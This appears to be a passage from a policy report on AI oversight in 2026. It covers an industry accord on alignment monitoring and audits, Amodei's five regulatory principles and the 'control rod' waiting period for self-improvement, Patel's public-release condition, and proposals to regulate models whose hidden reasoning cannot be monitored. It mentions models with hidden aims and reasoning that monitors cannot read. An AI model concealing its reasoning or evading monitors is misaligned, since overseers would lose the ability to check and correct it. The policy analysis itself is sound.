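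Each company promised four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

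Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. More importantly for disclosure, the information goes to the board, so a company could keep every promise without telling customers that its auditor had concluded that nobody could monitor the model's reasoning.

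The accord could still make a later disclosure law easier to comply with. Companies that keep their promises will have audit reports on file, and the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until then, a company can withdraw. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

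### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has gradually asked for more than disclosure. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported that in 2025 he wanted a federal standard under which developers would publish their plans to test for and reduce national security and other risks. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he considered transparency laws and similar steps "not enough". In September he wrote of Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) singled out this sentence as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

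His essay of 30 November proposes a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI's risks depend on how developers build it and that the field should slow down without stopping. Whether people lose control of a model depends partly, he writes, on "how well we can look inside it to see what it is actually doing". His five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in most detail, would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

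- They would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would publicly report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, and officials could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- A much more capable model would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before helping to improve its successors, and officials could extend the wait.
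- Officials could stop the training or use of models whose safety had not kept pace with their capability.

Only the first principle clearly gives the public new information, and that information is about incidents. The essay does not propose telling the public that a model is not understood. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei, sensitive material would go to evaluators or regulators and would "not necessarily" be published. Hot Air complains that many likely evaluators have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and its backers. Whether or not that is fair to particular organisations, the public would need to know about such ties if evaluators were to read material withheld from it.

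Amodei's plan would be stronger than a notice in one respect, because an official could stop a dangerous model after learning that its developer could not explain or monitor it. A notice leaves that decision to customers. Mowshowitz supports independently audited risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify them in a way that a reluctant company would find hard to game. Fixed questions about what a developer had failed to explain might help, though Amodei does not propose them.

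He would also let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new law. So a developer that honestly reported a risk but then ignored it could still be liable for the resulting harm.

### A speed limit, and Patel's condition

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod". It would give people time to study a new model before it is used to develop the next one.

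If a model takes b days to build and must then wait w days before it can be used to build the next, there can be at most 365/(b + w) generations a year. With b = 60, that is about six with no wait and 2.4 with a 90-day wait. Even if AI made building almost instantaneous, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow 4.9 generations a year if building took 60 days and up to 26 if it took no time. The calculation assumes that each model is needed to build the next, but companies could keep working with older models during the wait.

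On 2 December, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed an amendment under which no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, emphasises that the 90 days would start at release. If preparing the release took 45 days, the developer that takes 60 days to build a model would complete a generation every 195 days, or about 1.9 a year.

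Patel expects that without this condition, companies will keep their best models to themselves. Preparing a model for the public takes work that does not help build the next one, and releases that threaten jobs may provoke governments. As progress speeds up, the same delay also leaves a larger gap in ability between hidden and public models. His condition would bring hidden models under rules that begin at release. In California, for example, a developer would have to publish its report on a model before using that model to build the next one, whereas summaries of risk from internal use go only to the state.

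One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a model too unreliable for the public certainly cannot be trusted to build its successor, because before a company trusts a model with that work, it must solve every problem it must solve for release.

That argument is persuasive for hidden aims and weak monitoring, but less so for misuse. A released model is exposed to millions of strangers, some of whom want help with a weapon, while an internal model might be used only by 200 vetted researchers. A company might reasonably trust its monitors for internal use and still expect one determined outsider to get past them. Patel partly addresses this by letting companies add safeguards and make the public version refuse advanced AI research. But the more the two versions differ, the less the public learns about the internal version, which is being used to build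 the next model.

Public use would give researchers much more evidence of how a model behaves, but it would not explain how the model works. Users also could not observe what the model did on a company's internal servers.

### Calls to regulate hidden reasoning

After GPT-6 Astra's release, Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote that the model "should be removed from public use NOW" if OpenAI could not guarantee safety and "effectively monitor" it, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). His demand would make monitorability a condition of sale, which goes well beyond disclosure. He did not define effective monitoring, but a law would have to, because Astra was easier to monitor than its predecessor when monitors looked at its actions but usually harder when they looked at its reasoning.

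Congress had not turned that demand into a bill by mid-September, judging by the proposals described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence", and Casar repeated that call after Amodei's second essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Frontier Act auditors might well examine a model's hidden reasoning, but WLRN mentions no duty to tell the public about it.

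Legislation had largely stalled under a Republican Congress, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They would still face a president who has dismissed calls for regulation.

The EU could act without passing a new law. Article 53 lets the Commission amend the list of required documentation as technology develops, so the Commission could add a model's opaque serial depth, or a statement of what the developer tried and failed to explain. Companies would then have to work out this information. Under the present rules, they would give it to the AI Office on request, and the office would have to keep any trade secrets in it confidential.
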